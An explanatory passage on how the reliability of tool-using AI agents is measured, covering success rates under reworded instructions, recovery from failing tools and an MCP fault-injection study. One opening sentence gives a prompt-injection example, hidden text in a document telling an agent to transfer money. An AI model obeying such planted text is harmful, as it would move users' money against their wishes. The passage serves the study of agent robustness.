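An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a calendar or a booking system, to carry out a task. Agents can fail in more ways than a model that only writes an answer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, separates robustness to attacks from robustness to failing infrastructure, to different environments and to different instructions. An attacker might hide text in a document that the agent reads, instructing it to transfer money, whereas an ordinary user might only phrase a request unusually.

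*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The oracle checks the final state of the system, for example whether the right passenger has a confirmed reservation, and not the wording of the agent's answer. Two agents can take different steps and both pass, which avoids the problem of comparing programs.

Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash failed 5 of 160 runs with the original instructions (a 96.9% success rate) and 19 of 160 (88.1%) when the instructions included paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of the task. For GPT-4o, failures rose from 8 to 18. All these runs use the same 20 tasks, so a few awkward tasks could account for much of the difference for both models. The corrections also do more than reword the request, because an agent has to notice them and act on them.

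### Agents with failing tools

Gupta also made some tools time out, refuse requests or return incomplete data. A simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults. A more complex agent that also reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. The samples are too small to show that the simpler design is better, but there is no sign that reflection helped.

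The two agents also encountered different numbers of faults, because a fault can occur only when an agent calls a tool, and an agent that makes more calls will usually encounter more faults. Planning the faults without running the model therefore doesn't guarantee that every agent faces the same test.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with 1,350 combinations of conditions, that added faults to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. The faults were permanent, temporary or intermittent. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

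The 120-billion-parameter model kept no more of its original score than the 20-billion-parameter one. The software framework around the model seemed to matter more than its size. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise argues that greater capability doesn't necessarily make an agent more reliable. Two models from one family are too few to settle that question, but they do show that a model that scores higher with working tools won't necessarily score higher with broken ones.

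The experiment deliberately used many permanent faults, so the fall to 3.23 does not predict the score in ordinary use. A company could estimate its own expected score by weighting the two scores according to its records of tool failures. If faults this severe affected 2% of tasks, for example, the expected score would be 7.98.
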